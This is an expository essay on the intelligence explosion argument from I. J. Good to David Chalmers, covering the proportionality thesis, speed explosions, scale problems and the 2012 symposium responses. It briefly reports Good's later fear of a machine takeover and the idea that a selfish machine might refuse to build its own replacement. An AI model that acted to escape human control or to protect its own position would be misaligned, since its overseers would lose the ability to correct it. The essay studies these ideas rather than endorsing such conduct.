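# The intelligence explosion argument: its premises, its objections and simulated worlds

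## Good's argument and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of intelligent machines builds a more intelligent one. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for it in one paragraph of a 1965 paper. For decades the idea was discussed mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Philosophers paid it little attention until David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as premises and a conclusion. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls that article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal.

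If the argument holds, machines only a little more intelligent than people would lead, within decades and perhaps much sooner, to machines that exceed people in intelligence roughly as much as people exceed mice. Critics dispute almost every step. Some deny that machines can reach human level, or that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing. Others accept both points but expect the growth to level off, or expect somebody to stop it. A stranger question is what would change if the whole process ran inside a simulated world.

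### The argument of 1965

Good (1916–2009) trained as a mathematician at Cambridge and spent the war breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, where he worked with Alan Turing and talked with him about thinking machines. He was an early advocate of Bayesian statistics and taught at Virginia Tech from 1967. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM lecture, already described a machine designing a better machine, with Utopia or the extermination of the human race as possible results. The most often quoted version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) and reads as follows.

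1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

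Many quotations leave out the proviso in step 5, as Chalmers does. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, keeps it but complains that Good did not follow it up. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The proviso affects whether people could rest after the explosion, but not whether it happens, since steps 1 to 4 apply equally to a docile machine and a hostile one. Good also seems to have thought that people would not work out how to control the machine by themselves, because he has the machine telling them.

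People who quote the paper also tend to omit its first sentence, in which Good made the survival of man depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat attributes this view to the Cold War. Good saw many problems, including nuclear weapons, that human thinking was not solving, and he had already watched computing machines help to defeat Germany. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. He later changed his mind about the benefit. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines.

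### What the short argument leaves unsaid

There is a small gap between steps 3 and 4. A machine that designs better than people do can build something better than anything people can build, but this doesn't yet show that the new machine is better than the one that designed it. Chalmers closes the gap by noting that if people designed the first machine, it is one of the things people can build, so a machine better than all of those is also better than the first. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, which the first one designed, and to each machine after it.

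That gives a sequence in which every machine is cleverer than its maker, but Good's conclusion needs much more, starting with the first machine. His paragraph describes what follows once an ultraintelligent machine exists, and he had to argue separately that people could make one. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a decent guess sixty years on. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good answered that if such a machine were possible at all, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. He had given his reasoning in an earlier essay, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. There he proposed starting with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, going from there to that of a human baby at many times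 the expense, and then reaching the baby Newton for "a further small percentage increase in cost". So he thought it would take little extra engineering to get from an ordinary mind to a great one, though he gave no evidence for the percentage.

The argument also requires each machine's skill at design to produce a better designer. A machine might excel at every intellectual task its makers know of, but the next improvement might still require something else, such as a slow series of experiments. Chalmers's observation carries over from one generation to the next only if the more intelligent machine is also better at designing intelligent machines.

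The argument also depends on the size of the steps. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, the second gains 10 points, and each later gain is half the one before (5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on). Every machine in this series builds a cleverer one, but none of them reaches 120. Machines could therefore keep improving forever without an explosion. Good considered a ceiling on machine intelligence in 1962 and thought it "odds on" that there was none, but he offered little support for this. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the steps as the central open problem. He compares it to the number that governs a nuclear pile, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Below one, the reaction dies away. A little above one, it grows steadily, and far above one it explodes. The corresponding number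 for intelligence would be the return on using cognitive gains to make further gains, and nobody had measured it.

Finally, the argument requires that neither people nor machines refuse to build the next machine. Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This avoids replacing the machine, but a machine or a government might still oppose the creation of anything more intelligent.

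### The speed explosion

A second argument, often presented alongside Good's, concerns how fast machines think rather than what they are capable of thinking. Computing speed has long doubled at regular intervals. Suppose each doubling takes designers two years of work, and machines with human ability take over the designing. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then run twice as fast, so two years of work as they experience it (subjective time) take one calendar year. After the next doubling, the same work takes six months. Chalmers takes this version from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky.

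| Doubling | Designers' speed during the work | Calendar time taken | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8× | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512× | about 34 hours | 3.996 years |
| 20th | about 524,000× | about 2 minutes | just under 4 years |

The intervals form a geometric series, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, whose sum is 4. After *n* doublings the elapsed time is 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, which is always less than 4, while the speed is 2ⁿ and has no upper bound. On these assumptions, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

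The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had got to a similar place with a fuller model. Let $c$ be the size of the community of computer scientists, people and machines together, and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let $R$ be the rate of spending on machines. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

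Spending adds artificial researchers, more of them as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set $A = (\ln 2)/4$, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Eliminating $x$ leaves

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2} + R.$$

The square does the damage. When growth is proportional to $c$, the result is an ordinary exponential, which is finite at every date. When it is proportional to $c^2$, $c$ goes to infinity at a definite date. If a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the entire human community ($R = 1$), Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away. At a tenth of the spending it is 11.11 years, and at a hundredth 21.51. (Solving the equation exactly brings each date about a tenth of a year closer.)

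Solomonoff's equations don't require a machine cleverer than a human scientist, since they only measure how much human-level capacity money can buy. Chalmers credits him with the speed explosion, although the model is at least as much about what Chalmers calls a population explosion, a fast-growing number of artificial researchers. Both kinds of explosion are logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Conversely, each generation of machines could be cleverer than the last but take just as long to build.

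Gains in speed and intelligence combine well. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two subjective years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Twenty generations multiply speed by about a million and intelligence by a little less than seven, on whatever scale gives the 10 per cent a meaning. However many generations follow, the total time still stays under four years.

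Chalmers points out that the doublings cannot go on forever if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or if energy is finite. Solomonoff himself remarked that such an infinity usually marks the point where the equations stop being valid, and for the eleven-year case he claimed only a growth factor of at least 100. But a ceiling would undermine the weaker claim, that machines would go far beyond human capacity in a short time, only if it were close to the human level, which Chalmers thinks unlikely on the face of it. Good expected electronic components to run about a million times as fast as a neuron. Component speed is not thinking speed, so the figure is only suggestive, but a ceiling a million times above human speed would cut off the table at its twentieth row, after nearly all of the dramatic change had happened. There is no comparable figure for intelligence, and Hutter asks whether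 it has an upper bound at all.

The assumption that the whole cycle runs at the designers' speed is probably more damaging. If making and testing each new chip takes three months however fast anyone thinks, the intervals never fall below three months and their sum has no finite limit. Growth then becomes an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of about three months. This is still quick, since a thousandfold gain takes about six and a half years instead of four.

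An exchange on the Extropians mailing list in November 1996 shows how easily a speed explosion can be confused with an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that computing power doubling every two subjective years would be enough for any task, however its difficulty scaled. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered that computer power does not equal smartness and that the doubling needed a more detailed argument. Yudkowsky's reply works only if speed goes to infinity, and with any finite ceiling, Hanson's question about difficulty remains open.

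### AI, AI+, AI++ and "singularity"

Chalmers gives names to three levels of machine intelligence:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers counts speed separately, so a system does not move up this ladder by getting faster. He also assumes, for simplicity, that some measure of intelligence applies to every system on it. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to *far* surpass everybody at everything, so it is above the threshold for AI+, but Good's wording does not settle whether it would qualify as AI++. Chalmers can thus start the explosion from a lower level than Good did, and has less to prove about the first machine. Other writers use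 "superintelligence" for something more modest than AI++. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. A system could meet that standard and still fall far short of the mouse comparison.

"Singularity" is a less precise term. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and Vinge brought the term into its present use in 1983. Chalmers distinguishes three senses, from weakest to strongest. The loose sense covers any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which he adopts, is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion, and doesn't require anything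 to become infinite. The strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, as in the four-year series. An argument about the price of computer chips may support a singularity in the loose sense without supporting one in the moderate sense.

The people who popularized the term also predicted dates for the event. Good had guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, before settling on the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, but later dropped that estimate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a wide audience, forecast human-level AI by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, but Vinge's window and Kurzweil's forecast run until 2030.

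A missed date is evidence mainly against the trend used to predict it. Vinge and Yudkowsky based their dates on the growth of computer hardware. Good's paragraph gives no date and describes only what happens after somebody has built the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers thought software was the bigger bottleneck. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he still gave it better than even odds before 2100.

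## The case for an explosion, as Chalmers reconstructed it

Chalmers framed his version of the argument so that a missed date would not sink it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, the world will have AI++ before too long.

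"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals, so it also means within centuries. Chalmers chose these values to be conservative. He thought "within years" would be reasonable for the last step, and knew that some would say days.

The time limits are loose, but they distinguish the predicted explosion from slow gains in human intelligence. Hanson objected in a 2012 commentary that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce the same increase given long enough. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, so three hundred years would add 90 points, which might raise people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

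Chalmers calls the first premise, that there will be a machine equivalent to a human being, the equivalence premise. The second is the extension premise and the third the amplification premise. He bases the first mainly on the prospect of emulating a brain, and the second mainly on the expectation that people who have a method for making AI will soon improve it. Good's idea appears only in the third. The conclusion follows from the premises by elementary logic, and Chalmers wrote the argument out largely so that an opponent would have to say which premise is false.

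### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers's conclusion includes the clause "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as something that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war that destroys the chip factories, a treaty against building AI+, and a machine with no wish for a successor. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level is not a defeater, because machines under it would lack the capacity itself, and the amplification premise would be false. If anything that stops an explosion counted as a defeater, the conclusion would only be that an explosion will happen unless something stops it. Under Chalmers's narrower definition, an opponent can refute the argument without mentioning defeaters, so the conclusion has some content.

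Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources can count either as an unfavourable circumstance, and so a defeater, or as a missing capacity. He adds that this won't matter much for his purposes, but it may matter more than he thought. If each generation needs ten times the computing power of the one before, a shortage could mean that superintelligence never arrives. The amplification premise would still be true if the shortage counted as a defeater, but false if it counted as a missing capacity. An opponent should probably insist on the second reading, since on the first, "absent defeaters" would include the assumption that there are always enough chips.

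### The induction

Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by mathematical induction, which shows that a first case holds and that each case implies the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, human or artificial. (If AI+ has no sharp lower boundary, any AI+ more intelligent than its creator can serve as AI₁.) Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the two. One system is *significantly* more intelligent than another if its intelligence exceeds the other's by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is defined as one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ.

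The proof then runs as follows, in slightly smaller steps than Chalmers uses.

| Step | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If there is AI+, there is an AI₁ with a creator AI₀ | Definition |
| 2 | AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, so AIₙ is one of the systems that AIₙ₋₁ can create | Definition |
| 3 | AIₙ is more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁ by at least δ | Definition |
| 4 | AIₙ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create | The proportionality thesis |
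| 5 | That system would be at least δ more intelligent than AIₙ itself | Steps 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Absent defeaters, AIₙ creates it, and it is AIₙ₊₁ | Definition of a defeater |
| 7 | The same reasoning applies to AIₙ₊₁, so the sequence continues for every n | Induction |
| 8 | Enough steps of δ add up to AI++ | The choice of measure |

Six of the eight steps are uncontroversial. Step 8 raises a problem about scales that can be partly fixed. The argument depends almost entirely on step 4, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

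Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems in which each member can produce a more intelligent member of the same class, provided that people can build an AI+ that belongs to it. The thesis also only has to hold until superintelligence is reached, so if a hundred steps are enough, the hundred-and-first can fail. But the class does have to reproduce itself. If a method produces a highly intelligent machine that can't make another of its kind, the process ends after one step.

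In principle the chain could also begin below the human level, with a system that is mediocre overall but good at improving itself. Chalmers's example is the Gödel machine, a then-unimplemented design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code.

The induction treats AI₀, the creator of AI₁, as one mind, but in practice the creator is more likely to be a laboratory with hundreds of people and a century of published research to draw on. A machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest person there could still be worse at designing machines than the laboratory as a whole. Uziel Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to a symposium on Chalmers's paper, reports a related complaint from Hanson, who held that we should trace collective cognitive achievement rather than the level of individual systems. Chalmers could reply that the laboratory can run many copies of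 AI₁. The first round would then depend on the number of machines as well as on their intelligence.

### Steady gains and shrinking gains

Suppose every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and AI++ requires a hundredfold increase. After $n$ generations the increase is $1.1^n$, so the number of generations needed is

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48.3,$$

and the 49th generation crosses the line. Chalmers gives the general formula as $\log_\delta 100$, where δ is now the ratio between one generation and the next. The answer is sensitive to δ, which in the induction is simply whatever margin the first AI+ happens to have over its maker. If the first AI+ is twice as intelligent as its maker, seven generations are enough. If it is ahead by 1 per cent, the same increase takes 463.

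Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis might fail. A 10 per cent gain in one generation might allow only a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total is then

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21.$$

The series never gets more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point.

A small model covers the cases in between. Suppose that a designer better by a factor $g$ can design systems better by a factor $g^p$. If $p = 1$, a 10 per cent improvement in the designer gives a 10 per cent improvement in what it can design, which is exact proportionality. If $p = \tfrac12$, it gives about 5 per cent. Successive generations improve by the factors $g, g^p, g^{p^2}, \ldots$, and when $p$ is below 1 the total improvement approaches $g^{1/(1-p)}$. A first gain of 10 per cent leads to these results:

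| $p$ | Limit of the total increase | Generations to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 times | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 times | never |
| 0.98 | 117 times | 168 |
| 1 | none | 49 |
| 1.1 | none | 19 |

So superintelligence can still arrive if proportionality fails, but only if it fails slightly. Starting from a 10 per cent gain, a hundredfold increase requires $p$ to be about 0.98 or more. A larger first gain lowers the requirement, and 0.85 is enough if the first AI+ is twice as intelligent as its maker. The model keeps $p$ constant across generations for simplicity, but in a real sequence it might well start above 1 and end below it.

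### The choice of scale

All these figures depend on a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" means something. Chalmers points out that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

If the steady series starts at a score of 100, the scores run 100, 110, 121 and so on, up to about 10,700 at the 49th generation, roughly a hundredfold increase. Replacing each score with its logarithm to base 10 gives 2, 2.041, 2.083 and so on, up to about 4.03, roughly a doubling. The machines are the same, but the percentage gains are now 2.07, 2.03 and 1.99, and they shrink at every step.

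Chalmers repairs the argument by stipulating that δ is a ratio and that AI++ requires a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Repeated multiplication by a fixed ratio above 1 eventually passes any multiple, so step 8 follows by arithmetic. He also restricts the argument to measures that match intuition well enough for the chosen multiple to count as superintelligence, something like the gap between a person and a mouse. This excludes the logarithmic scale, on which a machine with 100 times the human score would score 200, or 10²⁰⁰ on the original scale, far more than anyone thinks superintelligence requires.

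The repair works logically, but it requires a single measure of intelligence that meets two conditions. A score 100 times the human score must represent a gap like the one between people and mice, and more intelligent machines must be proportionately better designers. Nobody has produced such a measure, and there is no guarantee that one exists.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds the problem no closer to being solved. He argues that even if people agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would still not know what numbers to attach to the ranks. He gives the example of chess, where a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one will beat the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and so roughly exponentially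 in strength. This affects one of the philosopher David Thorstad's arguments. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he doubts an explosion partly because exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in games such as chess and Go.

Ord notes that when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. If a series levels off, its logarithm does too. So on either scale, the steady series grows without limit and the series that stalls at 21 per cent levels off. But the choice of scale can change whether growth looks exponential or linear, and whether a given increase looks big.

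### Generations and years

The induction doesn't specify how long each generation takes. To justify the words "soon after", Chalmers adds a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains, so the steps after AI+ will take much less time than the step from people to AI+.

If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, this premise requires short generations. At two years per generation, 49 generations take 98 years, which barely counts as "within decades". Finishing in thirty years requires generations of about seven months, and finishing in ten requires generations of less than eleven weeks. Faster hardware shortens the thinking part of each cycle, but it doesn't obviously shorten the rest.

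Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time and expects it to be months or years for many of the ways AI could improve AI. He proves that a system cannot grow to infinity by a fixed date, however large its growth per generation, unless generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit in before then. A singularity in the strict sense would therefore require arbitrarily short cycles, which he thinks highly unlikely. The amplification premise is unaffected because it needs only a few dozen generations.

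### Chalmers's support for proportionality

Chalmers's argument depends heavily on the proportionality thesis, but he gives rather little support for it. He offers what he calls a prima facie case, based mainly on differences between people. He suggests that Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's in the scheme of things, yet Turing's designs led to the computer, while the average person's lead to nothing important. If small differences in design ability make such large differences to what people design, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence could easily lead to an increase of more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

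The comparison gives the thesis some support but doesn't quite establish it. The comparison is between the importance of the designs, whereas the thesis is about their intelligence, and no computer of Turing's day was nearly as intelligent as an average person. It also covers only one round, in which a person designs a machine, while the dispute is about dozens of rounds. A threshold would explain the facts just as well. Perhaps only minds above a certain level of intelligence can conceive of a universal computing machine, in which case the returns to intelligence might be enormous at that level and modest beyond it. Also, many people about as intelligent as Turing have designed little of importance.

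The search for better designs might also get stuck. A search that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, known as hill-climbing, can end on top of a low hill, where every small change makes things worse although much higher ground exists elsewhere. If minds like ours are on such a hill, gradual improvement would stall. Chalmers replies that designs can vary in so many dimensions that some path upward is likely to remain open. He adds that designers can spot a promising region some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls hill-leaping. Aeroplanes are a fair example, since people didn't develop them by gradually improving birds. But designers have to spot the distant hill first, and finding the next one may get harder as they use up the nearer ones. Hill-leaping makes it more plausible that better designs are within reach, but it doesn't show how much each round of design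 would gain.

In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a later conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Chalmers remarked that the hundred billion or so human minds so far occupy "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. If so, a ceiling just above human intelligence would be a strange coincidence, though the steps towards a distant ceiling could still be small. The blog post *The Singularity, Again* records a different reason for doubt from the philosopher Ned Block, who suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks". A more intelligent machine might then have a bigger bag without being any better at finding new tricks.

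### McDermott's objection

The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the induction itself in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012). Chalmers quotes him as calling the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit.

Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require every AIₙ₊₁ to be ahead of AIₙ by at least δ. In the series with halving gains, the machine that AI₁ builds is ahead of AI₁ by only about half of δ. It therefore doesn't qualify as AI₂, and the series isn't a counterexample to the proof.

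Chalmers is right about this, but it doesn't help his argument much. McDermott's series is what would happen if the proportionality thesis were false, and a definition can't prevent that. The objection then applies to step 4 instead of the conclusion. Chalmers more or less says so, since he grants that McDermott could still question the premise that each AIₙ will have a successor, but he denies that the formal point about limits gives any reason to question it.

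The word "exponentially" matters here too, because gains can shrink while their cumulative effect grows without limit. If each generation's gain is 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), the total eventually passes any bound. But a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, so such a series doesn't support a prediction of superintelligence within decades. A series can also converge to a limit far above the human level, as it does when $p$ is 0.98. Convergence is therefore a weaker objection than McDermott suggested, because an opponent also has to argue that the limit is low.

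McDermott also objected that Chalmers relies on extendible methods and that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the amplification premise does not depend on extendibility. He uses extendibility only to get from AI to AI+, where one modest extension is enough. He never expected a single method to lead all the way to AI++, and supposed that more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods. McDermott made a stronger claim in the full title of another report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and most computer scientists think it is false. One modest improvement to a working AI does not seem to require P = NP.

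Chalmers and McDermott disagreed less than this exchange suggests. McDermott allowed that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems, and he thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible.

### Speed and numbers as a fallback

Chalmers argues that even if algorithms are close to their limits, greater speed and greater numbers might produce something very close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. It would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, if not mice, and the gap would be greater still if hundreds of AI+ systems replaced the geniuses.

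Five years is about 158 million seconds, so to finish the project in one second, every mind in the team would have to run about 158 million times as fast as a human one. At the millionfold speed that Good expected of electronic components, the project would take about two and a half minutes, and the point would still hold.

But Chalmers himself doesn't count a gain in speed as a gain in intelligence, so this being isn't strictly an AI++. He claims only something "quite close to a singularity", and elsewhere in the reply he agrees with Hutter that examples like this one make it hard to draw a line between speed and intelligence. His choice of the Manhattan Project is a bigger problem, because much of that project consisted of building reactors and separating isotopes, and thinking faster would not have produced plutonium in a second. The fallback is most convincing for work that consists almost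 entirely of thought.

It also assumes that running more copies of an AI adds more research capacity. A reader and the post's author debated this in the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*, a forum post about a later defence of the hypothesis, which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote. The reader objected that running a second AI is not like hiring a second researcher, because an identical clone brings no new ideas or training. The author replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and have new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring from a fixed pool of people has to accept less and less talented ones. The reader then granted that the first few copies would add roughly as much as the original, but expected a company staffed entirely by copies to entrench the engineer's blind spots and biases, so the remaining disagreement was mainly about large numbers of copies.

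### The superteacher

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that what holds for designing machines may also hold for teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. He defined a superteacher as someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher at the activities of teaching. Since teaching teachers is one of those activities, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody follows Good's argument almost line by line, but hardly anybody expects its conclusion to come true. Teachers have taught teachers for thousands of years without an explosion. Because the two arguments have the same form, anything that makes Good's conclusion more believable must come from facts about machines.

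Chalmers finds two weak points in the parody. The first corresponds to the extension premise. People know how to train ordinary teachers, but no simple extension of their methods obviously yields a superteacher. The second is proportionality. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching than the colleague's pupils. He adds that in extreme cases the limited capacity of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable.

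The problem with extension mostly doesn't apply to AI. A teacher can choose what goes into a brain but can't redesign it, while an AI designer can make the learner larger or replace the rule by which it learns. Machines also aren't limited by the brain's capacity, and any limits they have may be much higher.

Proportionality is harder to defend. Chalmers says that it arguably fails for teaching even in ordinary cases, far from any limit of the brain. This is probably because pupils' results depend on much besides the teacher, such as talent and hours of practice. A machine's intelligence also depends on much besides its designer, including computing power, training data and the results of slow experiments. If those don't improve in step with the designer, $p$ falls below 1 for AI much as it does in a classroom. A defender of the explosion can answer that intelligent machines would improve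 these things too, by designing better chips or wasting fewer experiments. This may be true, but the defender needs evidence about chips and experiments, which Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't provide.

### The symposium of 2012

McDermott's response was one of 26 articles on Chalmers's paper that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2012, spread over two special issues. Awret, who edited them, had agreed the plan with Chalmers at a party at the end of a consciousness conference in Tucson. In his reply, Chalmers counted four articles wholeheartedly in favour of the claim that a singularity is likely, by Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and the physicist Frank Tipler. About eleven more leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, by Hanson, Dennett and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, and about seven were sceptical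 through and through. (That makes 25. The philosopher Richard Brown wrote about consciousness, and Chalmers puts him in none of the groups.)

Views differed between professions, but Awret invited many of the contributors, so this was not a representative poll. Of the eight AI researchers, three were wholeheartedly in favour, three sympathetic and two wholeheartedly sceptical. None of the nine philosophers was wholeheartedly in favour. Two of the enthusiasts also had arguments that did not rely on Chalmers's premises. Tipler derived the singularity from the physics of a collapsing universe, and Schmidhuber thought that his Gödel machines had nearly achieved it. Chalmers claimed no competence to judge the physics, and noted that the implementation of Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory.

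Chalmers had hoped that a numbered argument would force sceptics to say which premise they rejected. Only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged with the premises in detail: McDermott, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. Fewer than half of the 26 articles dealt mainly with whether human-level AI or a singularity would happen. The others discussed consciousness, personal identity, or life after a singularity.

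Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that his argument might largely depend on it. This is a little unfair to McDermott, whose shrinking series is one way the thesis could fail, and more unfair to Igor Aleksander, another of the AI researchers. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design, which directly contradicts the thesis. In his reply to Aleksander, Chalmers discussed how far off human-level AI is and whether its designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds, but he did not address diminishing returns.

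## The view that machines will not reach or pass human level

Most of the outright sceptics in the symposium attacked steps that come before the proportionality thesis. They doubted that people will ever build a machine as intelligent as a person, or that such a machine would soon lead to a more intelligent one. If they are right, the rounds of improvement would never begin, so it doesn't matter how much each one would gain.

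### Two arguments that people can build AI

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first relies on brain emulation, simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

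"Machine" here means any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. The body's other organs seem to be machines in this sense. Step 2 relies on the claim that people can in principle simulate physical processes to any accuracy, and on steady progress in simulating living things. The claim about physics shows only that emulation is possible. Simulating every atom in a brain would take an impractical amount of computing power, so emulation "before long" depends on a much coarser simulation being good enough.

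Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers replied that he expected good simulations of individual cells, their connections and their plasticity by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were seat-of-the-pants estimates, but the loose time limit helps his case, since Plotnitsky would have to argue that three centuries are too few.

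The second argument starts from evolution.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

People start with foresight and intelligence, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. Plotnitsky's worry applies here too, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than one brain. Chalmers replied that engineers need only some process that yields intelligence, and it can be quite different from evolution.

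### Objections from the nature of mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are more sophisticated than any machine. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence of arithmetic unprovable. A machine that reasons by such rules can't prove that sentence, but a person looking at the machine from outside can supposedly see that it is true. The physicist Roger Penrose also held that no computation can reproduce human thought, and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that follow no algorithm.

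A common answer to the Gödelian arguments is that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know this about rules complicated enough to describe a human mathematician. Chalmers also thinks the arguments fail, but he replies that even if they succeeded, the case for an explosion doesn't require AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If brains use an exotic quantum process, engineers could build devices that use it too.

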